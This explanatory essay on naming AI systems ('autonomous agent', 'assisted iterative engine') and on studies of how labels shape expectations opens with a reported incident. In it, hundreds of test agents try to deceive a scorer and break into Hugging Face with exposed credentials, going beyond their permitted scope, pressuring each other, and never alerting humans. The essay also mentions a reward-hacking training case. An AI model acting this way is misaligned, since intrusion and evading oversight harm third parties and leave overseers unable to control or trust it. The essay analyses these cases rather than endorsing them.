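Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these answers and received full marks, because OpenAI had not set up a scorer to check how they had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper describing the test and believed there was such a scorer, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

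That search led them to Hugging Face as a possible source of information about how the scoring worked. They found login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and on July 11 they got into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 worker systems in Hugging Face's production infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the others the next day.

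Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90 percent quickly joined in. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access, on the grounds that this would be manipulating a real person, and the other agent dropped the plan. The investigators document only one outright refusal and don't say why other agents stayed out, though Social Europe's essay describes a minority that refused on ethical grounds.

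The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. This weakens the evidence, because the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught several errors and warn that the model's summaries may have been too charitable.

### Two readings of the incident

According to Rao, interpretations range from an outbreak of machine civilisation to an ordinary security failure. A column on the website of the Brussels university VUB criticises the first interpretation as anthropomorphic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described three successive "AI civilisations" whose members cooperated and sacrificed themselves.

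One reading of the incident is that the agents showed no agency and did what training had shaped them to do. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Social Europe's essay, whose refusal test these agents failed, also discounts these sacrifices, arguing that such systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves, that training had taught these models to help each other, and that the word "sacrifice" comes from the human-sounding language their makers gave them.

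OpenAI's findings support part of this. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for it. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and harness of the company's ordinary products.

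Neither finding rules out agency. Rewards shape people's habits too, and an accountant who doesn't steal at one firm may steal at another where everyone else does.

On one reading, the agents in the incident showed a good deal of agency in how they worked. They divided up jobs, tested hypotheses and dropped those that failed. One gave up a risky experiment after estimating that the danger to its own task outweighed what the others would learn. This behaviour shows many of the capacities on Chai and Railton's list.

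The agents also seem to have known that they were breaking the rules, although Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking". Investigators later found that agents had noted, in the reasoning they wrote out before acting, that they had permission to attack only the test server. One acknowledged that the break-in was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is a recognisable, if poor, justification, though it may not have affected what the agent did.

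It is harder to say whether the agents had ends of their own. The sacrifices count against the claim in Social Europe's essay that they stayed wholly focused on their assigned goals. No person had asked an agent to fail its own task so that others could cheat at theirs. The requests came from other agents, some of which recruited volunteers and pressured those that hesitated. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. After another agent pressed it to keep its promise, it reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead, though the investigators didn't confirm that it ran the experiment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

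However, an agent can pursue an end that no person assigned without that end being its own. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken each other's requests as instructions. Helping other agents was probably a habit from training in teamwork, and the transcripts contain little sign that agents examined the habit and decided to keep it. The incident is strong evidence of functional agency but weak evidence of self-direction over ends. It gives no reason to think blaming the agents would make sense.

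Powell denies that agents on the loose show a simple failure of control or that they have intentions. He argues that language is too open for any instruction to determine what a system built on language will do. This may explain why agents misread vague requests, but it explains less about the Hugging Face case, where the agents understood the limits on their task well enough to discuss how to get around them.

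| Case | Agency | Moral responsibility | Self-direction over ends | Autonomous under the three-condition definition? | Works unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock program | No, except on loose accounts | No | No | No | Yes |
| Coding agent | Disputed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Employee under orders | Yes | Yes | Yes, though not within the task | Yes, as a person | Often not |
| Company | Yes, if groups can act | Disputed | Yes, through its board | Disputed | Mostly |
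| Six-year-old | Yes | In part | In part | No clear verdict | Rarely |
| Agents at Hugging Face | Yes on functional accounts | No | Doubtful | No | Yes, for days |

The repaired version drops the responsibility condition. This doesn't change whether the stock program or the coding agent counts as autonomous, but it matters more for the agents at Hugging Face. They fail the three-condition definition whatever one thinks about their goals, because nobody can sensibly blame them. Under the repaired version, whether they are autonomous depends entirely on whether they could assess and revise their goals.

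### Not autonomous, and not supervised

The last two columns of the table vary independently. The worker destroying coats is autonomous even though a manager is standing over him. The agents at Hugging Face were not autonomous in the strict sense, yet they attacked another company for days before anyone at OpenAI realised.

According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on June 27, and staff traced it to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run that were already leaving each other messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. It noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning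 signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found that none of the agents tried to alert a human either, though between three and six considered it.

A buyer or regulator who learns that a system is not autonomous in the strict sense therefore still doesn't know whether anyone is watching it or how much damage it can do. Social Europe's essay accepts this, since it denies that the agents had any agency but still calls the incident potentially terrifying, because people had built an instrument they couldn't handle safely. A system that only follows goals people gave it may still do things those people didn't want.

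### Autonomy as a cluster concept

The three-condition definition requires all three conditions, whereas a cluster concept applies to anything that has enough of several features, none of which is strictly necessary. "Game" is the usual example. Many games have rules, competition, luck or amusement, but it is hard to name one feature that all games share.

A cluster concept of autonomy might have five features, any three of which would be enough: working unsupervised, choosing means, acting for reasons, revising ends and being open to blame. The stock program has one of these, the coding agent clearly has two, and the employee has at least three even with his manager present. The agents at Hugging Face worked unsupervised and chose their means, so they would qualify if they also acted for reasons. They would then be autonomous without being responsible, which the three-condition definition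 rules out.

Treating the conditions as features that count toward autonomy, with none strictly required, handles the six-year-old better because features can be present to a degree. It also explains why people who agree about the facts still disagree about whether to use the word "autonomous", since they weight the features differently. But the concept doesn't determine whether three features are enough or four are needed, so a company can choose whichever threshold makes its product count as autonomous or not, as it prefers. Critics also can no longer infer that a system isn't autonomous because nobody can blame it, since a missing feature counts against autonomy without ruling it out.

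Another worry is that the five features belong to two separate ideas. Working unsupervised is part of operational autonomy, while revising ends is part of self-governance. Adding up the features produces one total for both ideas, so a system could reach the threshold by having enough features of either. The Montreal research consortium IVADO (2026) raises a similar problem in the programme of its symposium on agency, asking how anyone can compare philosophical and technical criteria without "referring to different things under the same concept".

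### Autonomous from whom, and in what

Under a relational definition, a system is autonomous only from a particular party and in a particular respect. A full statement of autonomy therefore has the form "x is autonomous from y in z". The care robot may be autonomous from the nurse in timing its reminders, but not from the doctor in choosing which medicines to mention.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were autonomous from OpenAI's staff in how they pursued a passing score, but not from OpenAI's training, which had given them their persistence and their habit of cooperating. They were also not all autonomous from one another. Wijk and colleagues sampled thirty agents at random and found that nine had at some point received jobs that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Of a hundred agents that joined during the busiest hour, about a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division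 of labour as a reason, according to a classification that the investigators didn't have time to check closely.

Relational definitions in this sense don't depend on how people see the system. Whether a nurse can overrule the care robot's timetable, for example, is a fact about the robot and the nursing home. Timaite and Castelle also call agency relational, but they mean that it emerges when people treat something as an agent. The article that *Behind the Paper* introduces uses the word in another way, for action spread across people, artificial systems and the institutions that supervise them. That fits the incident too, since the break-in depended on OpenAI's decision to resume testing as well as on what the agents did.

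A relational definition is too easy to satisfy. It would make a pebble autonomous from the government in where it rolls. The obvious fix is to require that x be an agent, but that brings back the dispute about what an agent is. A relational definition also doesn't replace self-governance, because a being could be free of every other party and still have no ends of its own, like the bankrupt shop's forgotten agent.

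## What the name "assisted iterative engine" says and leaves out

"Autonomous from the nurse in timing its reminders" may describe a care robot accurately, but it is too long for a name. Critics who think "autonomous agent" is an overstatement might want a more modest short name, such as "assisted iterative engine". This is not an established term, though OpenKoi's *Iteration Engine* uses a similar phrase for the core of one program, which plans, executes, evaluates and refines its work until the result is good enough or the budget runs out.

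### Word by word

The word "assisted" leaves it unclear who is helping whom. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) follows the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman in contrasting assistance with autonomy. In assisted driving or writing, a person uses technology to automate or improve some well-defined parts of the job and keeps overall control. In the "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues propose, the user helps the agent and may have little control.

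On either reading, the name implies that somebody is present while the system works. If the developer's earlier work of writing the request and supplying the tests counted as assisting the coding agent, all software would be assisted, because somebody wrote and started every program.

*Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) uses "assisted" to describe a run, not a system. The researchers gave an agent scheduling problems, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible. In an "autonomous run", they set it one task, such as finding a schedule of length 411 where the best known was 412. The agent chose its own method and worked without human input for a fixed time. In an "assisted run", the researchers gave goals and feedback, supplied papers and managed the computing resources, but wrote none of the solving code. If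 the agent's name included "assisted", it would be wrong during autonomous runs.

"Iterative" fits better, because the coding agent works in a loop, but the word leaves out the agent's self-direction over means. Much simpler procedures are iterative too. To find the square root of 2, one can start with a guess of 1 and repeatedly average the guess with 2 divided by the guess, which gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. This procedure repeats a single formula, whereas the coding agent moved from the pricing code to the refund code because of a test result.

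"Iterative" doesn't imply that anyone is helping, either. *What is loop engineering?* (Belcic and Stryker, 2026), an explainer published by IBM, describes designing agent loops that need minimal human intervention, so that people don't have to prompt the agent at every step. "Iterative" therefore fits awkwardly with "assisted".

Calling an AI system an engine suggests that it has no agency and that its operator is responsible for what it does, because a car's engine supplies power while the driver decides where to go. Whether the system lacks agency is disputed, since the coding agent is an agent on functionalist accounts such as Chai and Railton's. "Engine" is also vague about which part of the system it means. In OpenKoi it means a component, but someone who hears that the shop has bought an engine may not know whether that means the model, the harness or both.

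### Four tests of a name

A good name for an AI system should pass four tests:

- *Truth*: each word is true of the system in the way people are using it.
- *Separation*: the name doesn't also fit things that people need to tell apart from the system.
- *Responsibility*: the name leads people to those who should answer for what the system does.
- *Speech*: people can use the name in an ordinary sentence, and its short form doesn't mislead.

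*Toward Agentic Software Engineering Beyond Code* (2025) lists similar considerations for software engineering terms: coverage, acceptance, consistency and philosophical alignment. Coverage includes accuracy, so it overlaps with truth. Acceptance includes whether people in a profession would accept an AI agent having their job title. That counts in favour of "engine", which isn't anybody's job title. Philosophical alignment includes asking who came up with a term and why, which is a useful check on names that sellers choose for their own products.

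Three cases show how the names differ. A chat assistant helps someone book a holiday and asks before each search and booking. A coding agent works through the shop's bug reports while the developer is asleep. Two hundred coding agents divide up a large program and send each other messages about it. The table applies the truth test. It leaves aside whether any of these systems has agency in a demanding sense.

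| Name | Chat assistant | Overnight coding agent | Two hundred agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous agent" | False | True of its operation, not of self-governance | True of the group's operation, less clearly of each member |
| "Agentic system" | True on loose definitions | True | True |
| "Tool-using model" | True | True, but leaves out the loop | True, but leaves out the number of copies and their messages |
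| "Assisted iterative engine" | True | "Assisted" is false | "Assisted" is misleading, since the help comes from other agents |

"Agentic system" applies to every case, so it distinguishes them poorly. A manager who hears that the shop uses an agentic system can't tell whether it asks permission for everything or runs all night alone. "Autonomous agent" distinguishes the overnight coding agent from the chat assistant, but it also describes most adult humans. "Tool-using model" excludes a chatbot without tools, but it covers both a model that runs a single web search and one that edits for eight hours. "Assisted iterative engine" would fit the square-root procedure if a student supplied the first guess and watched a calculator do the rest.

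The responsibility test is harder to apply, because in law the word "agent" implies a principal, who often has to answer for the result. In *What I talk about when I talk about agentic AI*, von Csefalvay (2025) recalls wanting the word to convey ideas of delegation, responsibility and authority. He is a former lawyer and was among the early writers on agentic AI in 2023. He now regrets this and says he would argue for any other term. He points out that most people associate "agent" with human jobs, such as estate agents and customer service agents. He wonders whether the word made those workers seem replaceable and so helped to justify redundancies, but gives no evidence that it did.

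Adding "autonomous" weakens the legal sense of "agent", because it suggests that nobody directs the system. "Agentic system" and "tool-using model" don't suggest who is responsible. "Engine" suggests that the operator is responsible, which is right if the shop gave the coding agent access to customer records for no good reason, but not if the maker trained the model badly. "Assisted" could make matters worse by leading people to blame the developer for careless supervision when the overnight agent miscalculates refunds, even though the shop never arranged for anyone to supervise it.

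"Assisted iterative engine" has nine syllables, against six for "autonomous agent" and five each for the other two names, so people would probably shorten it to "engine", just as they mostly shorten "autonomous agent" to "agent". Shortening it would remove the false claim about assistance, but also any reminder that a person should be there.

"Assisted iterative engine" is therefore a fair but clumsy name for the chat assistant. For the overnight coding agent, it is worse than "autonomous agent" in one important respect, because it wrongly implies that someone is watching.

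### The case for renaming

People complained about flattering names for programs long before there were AI agents. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised researchers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He thought that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what he ought to prove, and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, and then seeing whether the researcher can convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

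*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, describes another of McDermott's examples, a program that represented happiness as a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the program only links HAPPINESS to G1073, which is much less impressive.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), extends McDermott's criticism to the way companies and researchers talk about finished systems. IBM, for instance, said its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". Researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When programs outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", headlines said computers were becoming better readers than humans, although the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill.

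Melanie Mitchell argues that such words can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, despite the common defence that experts know the words are just shorthand. The headlines give some support to her claim about the public. Her claim about experts needs different evidence, because an expert who says that a program "thought" it would win may know exactly what the program computed.

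McDermott's test also applies to the coding agent. If we rename it G0034, the log still shows that it ran the tests, corrected the discount, found a problem in the refund code that nobody had mentioned, and stopped once everything passed. Unlike the link between HAPPINESS and G1073, it still looks capable under a meaningless name. The log supports calling it an agent in the computing sense, and autonomous in the sense of working unsupervised, but does not support the claim that it has purposes of its own.

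But McDermott's test also counts against "engine". He recommended a symbol with no meaning, whereas "engine" implies that the system has no agency, just as "agent" may imply that it does. By his standard, someone who prefers "engine" must also show that the system fits the name.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) argue in *Reframing AI Discourse* that confusion about "autonomy" leads the public to attribute something like human autonomy to machines, and that "sociotechnical blindness" hides the people involved at every stage of a system's design and deployment. They propose describing AI research as the design of computational artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer having fully specified their course of action. This describes self-direction over means more accurately than "iterative" does, but it is too long to be a name.

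"Assisted" would do little to reduce sociotechnical blindness, because at best it reminds people of whoever is present during the run, not of those who trained the model, chose its tools or decided to release it. Rehak similarly thinks that describing AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that program, buy and deploy them. "Engine" may help a little, since people are used to asking who built an engine and who was running it.

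Johnson and Verdicchio also object that "autonomy" suggests something out of human control and worth fearing. That objection was stronger in 2017 than it is now. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were out of OpenAI's control for days, so a name that made people worry about losing control would not have misled them.

### Bent's proposal to keep "agent" and tighten it

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) agrees that the current vocabulary causes trouble but wants to define "agent" more strictly instead of replacing it. One AI conference paper uses "agents" for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while another from the same conference uses it for programs that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. Researchers who test "agents" may therefore be testing very different things. Wooldridge and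 Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise term".

Under Bent's proposal, a system has to meet three minimum requirements to be an agent:

- It has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment.
- It pursues goals, which may come from outside, by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts them to its environment.
- It maintains and updates a representation of its environment, which persists between interactions.

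Systems that pass are then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, goal complexity, temporal coherence (keeping track of things over time), learning and autonomy. Bent calls the overall degree "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical weight of "agency".

Simple chatbots fail the requirements, and language models with tools are an edge case that depends on how engineers built them. The chat assistant that books holidays probably passes, because its bookings last and it keeps track of the trip. Asking for permission lowers its autonomy rating but doesn't disqualify it. The overnight coding agent clearly meets the requirements about effects and goals. However, if the harness deletes the agent's text record after each run, it is unclear whether the agent's awareness "persists between interactions", even though it kept track of the work all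 night.

Bent's five ratings are more informative than a single word, but readers still have to look at all of them. For example, a standard robot vacuum cleaner and a personal assistant built on a language model both get an intermediate rating for autonomy. They differ in goal complexity: the vacuum cleaner only reaches the threshold level, while the assistant balances scheduling, travel and phone calls. The ratings are qualitative judgements so far, and Bent says the field needs robust quantitative measures.

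Bent considers the objections that a strict definition might exclude valuable research, that five dimensions might oversimplify complex systems, and that nobody can enforce a definition in such a decentralised field. On enforcement, Bent replies that researchers can adopt the framework as they find it useful. That is realistic, but it gives researchers who benefit from a loose definition no reason to adopt the framework.

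### The case against a modest name

A modest name may make people underestimate what a system does unsupervised. Suppose the shop's manager reads "assisted iterative engine" on an invoice and decides not to pay anyone to review the overnight edits, because he assumes the product includes assistance. The word "autonomous" would have been a useful warning to him, even if the coding agent doesn't govern itself.

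Established names are also hard to change. People still say "autonomous vehicles" although SAE International advises against "autonomous", and no comparable body sets the vocabulary for AI agents. Willison kept the word "agent" despite disagreement about its meaning, and von Csefalvay uses "agentic AI" throughout the essay in which he regrets the term.

Researchers change names quickly when their reputations depend on it. Melanie Mitchell recalls that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, during a slump in AI funding, people advised her not to put "artificial intelligence" on job applications. People working on machine learning were later quick to distinguish it from the discredited field of AI. But "machine learning" was no more modest a name, since Mitchell counts "learning" among the words that make programs sound more human than they are. This suggests that a new name catches on when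 it suits the people using it, whether or not it is more accurate.

Another argument against renaming is that old words often acquire technical senses without harm. A "computer" was once a person who did calculations, and people don't expect a laptop's memory to work like a person's. *The Language Labyrinth* (2023) similarly holds that AI's problematic terms do no harm while specialists use them among themselves, but that they cause trouble when they spread to other fields and lose their context and limitations.

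Specialists can mislead each other too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as "self-action", meaning how much an agent acts without human intervention. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) uses "autonomy" for formulating a plan and "agency" for executing a given one. An agent that makes its own plan but stops for approval at every step has low autonomy by the first definition and high autonomy by the second. *Agentic Software Engineering* also applies "high agency" to workflows whose steps a developer has fixed in advance, although most philosophers would say that such workflows have very little agency.

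Using an old word in a new sense does harm only if the old meaning could affect people's decisions. The human sense of "memory" doesn't change how people use a laptop, but the human sense of "autonomous" might change whom they blame when an AI system gets a refund wrong. The everyday sense of "assisted" might change whether they check the refund.

One solution is to leave supervision out of the system's name and record it separately for each run, as the scheduling researchers did. The shop could write "coding agent, unattended from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m." and change the entry when somebody stays to watch. This answers the manager's question about supervision, though it doesn't settle whether the system has agency.

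### Predictions about what the name would change

Both sides make assumptions about how people react to names, and an experiment could test them. Suppose several groups read the same account of the coding agent's night, when it made forty edits, one of which caused wrong refunds. The account doesn't mention whether anyone approved the edits. One group's version calls the system an "autonomous agent" and another's calls it an "assisted iterative engine". If names matter as the arguments suggest, the "engine" group should differ from the "agent" group as follows.

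| Expectation | Predicted difference with "assisted iterative engine" | Is the change an improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| The system has purposes of its own | Weaker | Yes |
| The system itself deserves blame | Weaker | Yes |
| The operator should answer for the wrong refunds | Stronger | Usually, but not if the maker was at fault |
| A person approved most of the edits | Stronger | No |
| The system can finish long tasks alone | Weaker | No |
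| The system could cause damage outside its task | Weaker | No, if it has the access to do so |

A third group should read about "G0034". If its answers match those of the "assisted iterative engine" group, the name "autonomous agent" raised people's expectations. If they match those of the "autonomous agent" group, "assisted iterative engine" lowered them. A fourth group could read about an "iterative engine" to isolate the effect of "assisted". Its members should be less likely than the "assisted iterative engine" group to think that a person approved the edits.

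It is harder to predict how carefully people would check the system's work. They might check an "assisted iterative engine" more carefully because it sounds less capable than an autonomous agent, or less carefully because they assume somebody has already checked. The experimenters could ask each group to review the forty edits, then count how many people find the faulty one. If the "assisted iterative engine" group finds it less often than the "iterative engine" group, the word "assisted" has made people less careful.

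Any differences should shrink once people have used the system for a few weeks and seen what it does alone. If the differences persist among developers who read its logs every day, that would support Melanie Mitchell's claim that names influence experts as well as the public.

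## Evidence on whether names change what people expect of a machine

In several experiments, researchers changed only the words used to describe a machine or its work. None compares "autonomous agent" with a more modest name for the same system. The closest one compares an "AI tool" with an "AI employee".

### An AI tool and an AI employee

In 2026, Wiles and her team, working with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), gave managers the same five documents, all with planted errors, and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, one group read that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that a human colleague named Alex had done the work. Success, a business magazine, reports that 1,261 people took part and that the team counted 813 responses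 as reliable.

The labels made little difference across the whole sample, but they mattered among managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee. These managers monitored the AI employee's work 16 percent less than the AI tool's. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, these managers also relied more on other people's reviews and shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. One manager told the researchers that the organisation had named an agent Kevin, and that when something went wrong, people there asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

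BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) makes the effect sound more general. It reports that when researchers framed AI as an employee, managers found 18 percent fewer errors, held individuals less accountable by 9 percentage points, and held the AI more accountable by 8. The summary doesn't mention a subgroup. If the differences across the whole sample were small, a company that has never treated AI as staff shouldn't assume that the word "employee" would affect its managers this way.

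The subgroup was also small. Fortune (2026) reported in May that more than 20 percent of the managers had AI agents on their company's organisation chart. If the share was similar among the 813, only about 60 managers in the subgroup saw each label. Comparisons between groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary), but they often miss smaller differences and can exaggerate those they find. Someone should repeat the experiment with more managers from companies that list AI agents on their organisation chart.

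The "employee" label also gave ALEX-3 a place in the hierarchy, which the tool did not have. A manager might check a subordinate's work less because subordinates usually have duties of their own, whatever anyone calls them. That could explain why the label mattered only in companies where AI agents already appear on the organisation chart, since "employee" describes a working arrangement only in those companies. But they may differ from other companies in other ways, for instance by employing managers who already trust AI more.

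Interviews suggest a similar problem with the word "teammate". In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers said that treating a language model as a teammate made it unclear who was responsible for an error. One user researcher said that once the model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some participants therefore delayed using capable systems or avoided them. So a flattering label may discourage some people from using a system, even if it leads others to check its work less. The participants did find the idea of a teammate useful for brainstorming, where nobody treats the output as final.

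### Human-like descriptions and warning labels

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whole passages instead of single names. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Most participants read seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory writing about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these read a version with human-like wording, which stated that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others read a plain version that referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

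Before and after reading, participants answered questions about whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace workers and whether safety testing is effective. They also ranked who was responsible when AI caused harm. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours, and participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself.

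The wording had little or no effect on any of this. To check that a single session could change people's minds, the researchers gave another 100 participants articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and those participants' views changed substantially. The claims about AI in a text therefore mattered much more than its use of human-like verbs.

This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect. The researchers excluded people who had failed a reading test, which left 366 readers of human-like wording and 352 of plain wording. A conventional test on groups of this size has a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation but could miss a smaller one. Hou and colleagues leave open whether repeated exposure over months has an effect. The exclusions are also a limitation, because people who skim a text may rely on its vocabulary more than careful readers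 do.

In one example, recommendation systems were "smart engines" in the human-like version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the plain version. "Smart" was probably the main reason for the change, but "engine" was removed too, so people who propose "engine" as a neutral word, as in "assisted iterative engine", can't assume that everyone regards it as neutral.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Langer and colleagues (2022) described decision-making systems with terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence", and found that the choice of term affected how complex laypeople thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. Inie and colleagues (2024) compared human-like and plain descriptions of AI products. Hou and colleagues cite that study and one by Dorsch and Deroy (2025) as finding no overall effect of human-like or trust-related language on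 judgments of AI products, though the effects may depend on the technology, the wording and what the researchers measure. The results may differ because a category word such as "computer program" brings to mind a different kind of machine, whereas replacing "decides" with "calculates" does not. "Engine" and "agent" are category words, so the studies of verbs may understate the effect of these two names.

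Changing what people think of a system may not change what they do with it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. They saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a notice that it was sycophantic, or a notice that also described the effects of sycophancy. The notice about sycophancy reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations. This is a small difference. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the notice would have the lower trust about 55% of the time. The labels had only a limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people.

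A warning label is more explicit than a name because it describes a fault and may explain why the fault matters. If a warning barely changes whether people follow advice, changing "agent" to "engine" probably wouldn't make them much more careful. However, the participants were discussing their own lives with a chatbot that made them feel understood, and the labels didn't reduce that feeling. The result may not apply to developers reviewing code, who have less reason to be won over in this way.

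### Five names for driving systems

The clearest evidence that a product name matters comes from cars. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, conducted in 2018 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The survey covered SAE level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. Interviewers asked about five names then on the market: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist.

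Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random. The interviewers didn't mention the car brands or explain what the systems did. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48 percent of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other names. More people also thought it safe to text or read a book while using Autopilot than with the other systems, and 6 percent thought a nap would be all right, compared with 3 percent for the others.

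None of the five systems could reliably manage speed and lane-keeping in every situation, and all of them required an attentive driver. Four gave a warning if they did not detect hands on the wheel. The fifth, Super Cruise, instead used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead. The drivers were more willing to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, which gave the warning, than with Super Cruise, which did not.

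The survey is better evidence that "Autopilot" raises expectations than that "assist" lowers them. Three of the other names contain "assist" or "assistant", but Super Cruise contains neither and also scored 33 percent or less. ProPilot Assist scored no higher, although its name includes "pilot".

Even the result for Autopilot may not come entirely from the word. Autopilot was famous by 2018, and some drivers must have recognised the name and remembered a video or something Tesla's chief executive had said. Teoh's survey can't separate what the word suggests from what people had learned from Tesla's publicity. Including a made-up name with no associations would have shown how many drivers think hands-off driving is safe whatever the system is called.

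The drivers also reported only what they thought was safe, not what they did. IIHS mentions fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but those drivers had owned or used the car, so they knew more about the system than its name. The crashes show that the misuse is real but not how much of it the name caused.

### The California case over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

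California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla in November 2023 of misleading advertising. The case covered the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a sentence on Tesla's website saying that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025.

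Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that the judge found both names misleading. She found "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She considered "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than plainly false, but held that Tesla had exploited the ambiguity. Tesla had long argued that the word refers to aircraft systems, which do much of the flying but still need a pilot. The judge thought a reasonable person could nevertheless believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention.

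On 16 December 2025, the California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted the judge's findings but reduced her proposed penalties, which were 30-day suspensions of Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences. The department stayed the manufacturing suspension permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the department said in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

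Tesla complied but sued the department in February to reverse the order and regain the right to use both names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). Tesla said in its filing that nobody could buy a car with these features without seeing repeated statements that the features do not make the car autonomous.

If that is true, it matters for the evidence as well as for the law. People in Teoh's survey heard only the name "Autopilot" over the telephone, while buyers on the web page read the name and then several warnings that the car isn't autonomous. The survey can't show how many buyers would still think it safe to take their hands off the wheel after reading those warnings.

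The judge who ruled on Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving wrote that the department may act against misleading advertising without evidence that it has actually deceived or harmed anyone. *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* quotes her decision and reports Tesla's response that not one customer had come forward with a problem. Electrek reports that she considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims. But the legal issue was whether the advertising was likely to mislead a reasonable person, and a name can meet that standard without anyone measuring how much it changes drivers' behaviour.

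Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California bring class actions over the self-driving claims. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the reason was that there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware. The ruling didn't find the statement true or harmless, but it illustrates how hard it is to trace people's beliefs to particular words when they learned about a product in different ways.

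Researchers could use the change of name as a test by comparing how often drivers in California and in other states ignored warnings to pay attention, before and after February 2026. They would have to allow for software updates and for the many owners who bought their cars under the old name. A clear fall in ignored warnings only among new Californian buyers would still be better evidence than an opinion survey. The word "supervised" is more useful to test than "assisted" would be, because it indicates what the driver should do.

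### Who people blame when a system chooses more for itself

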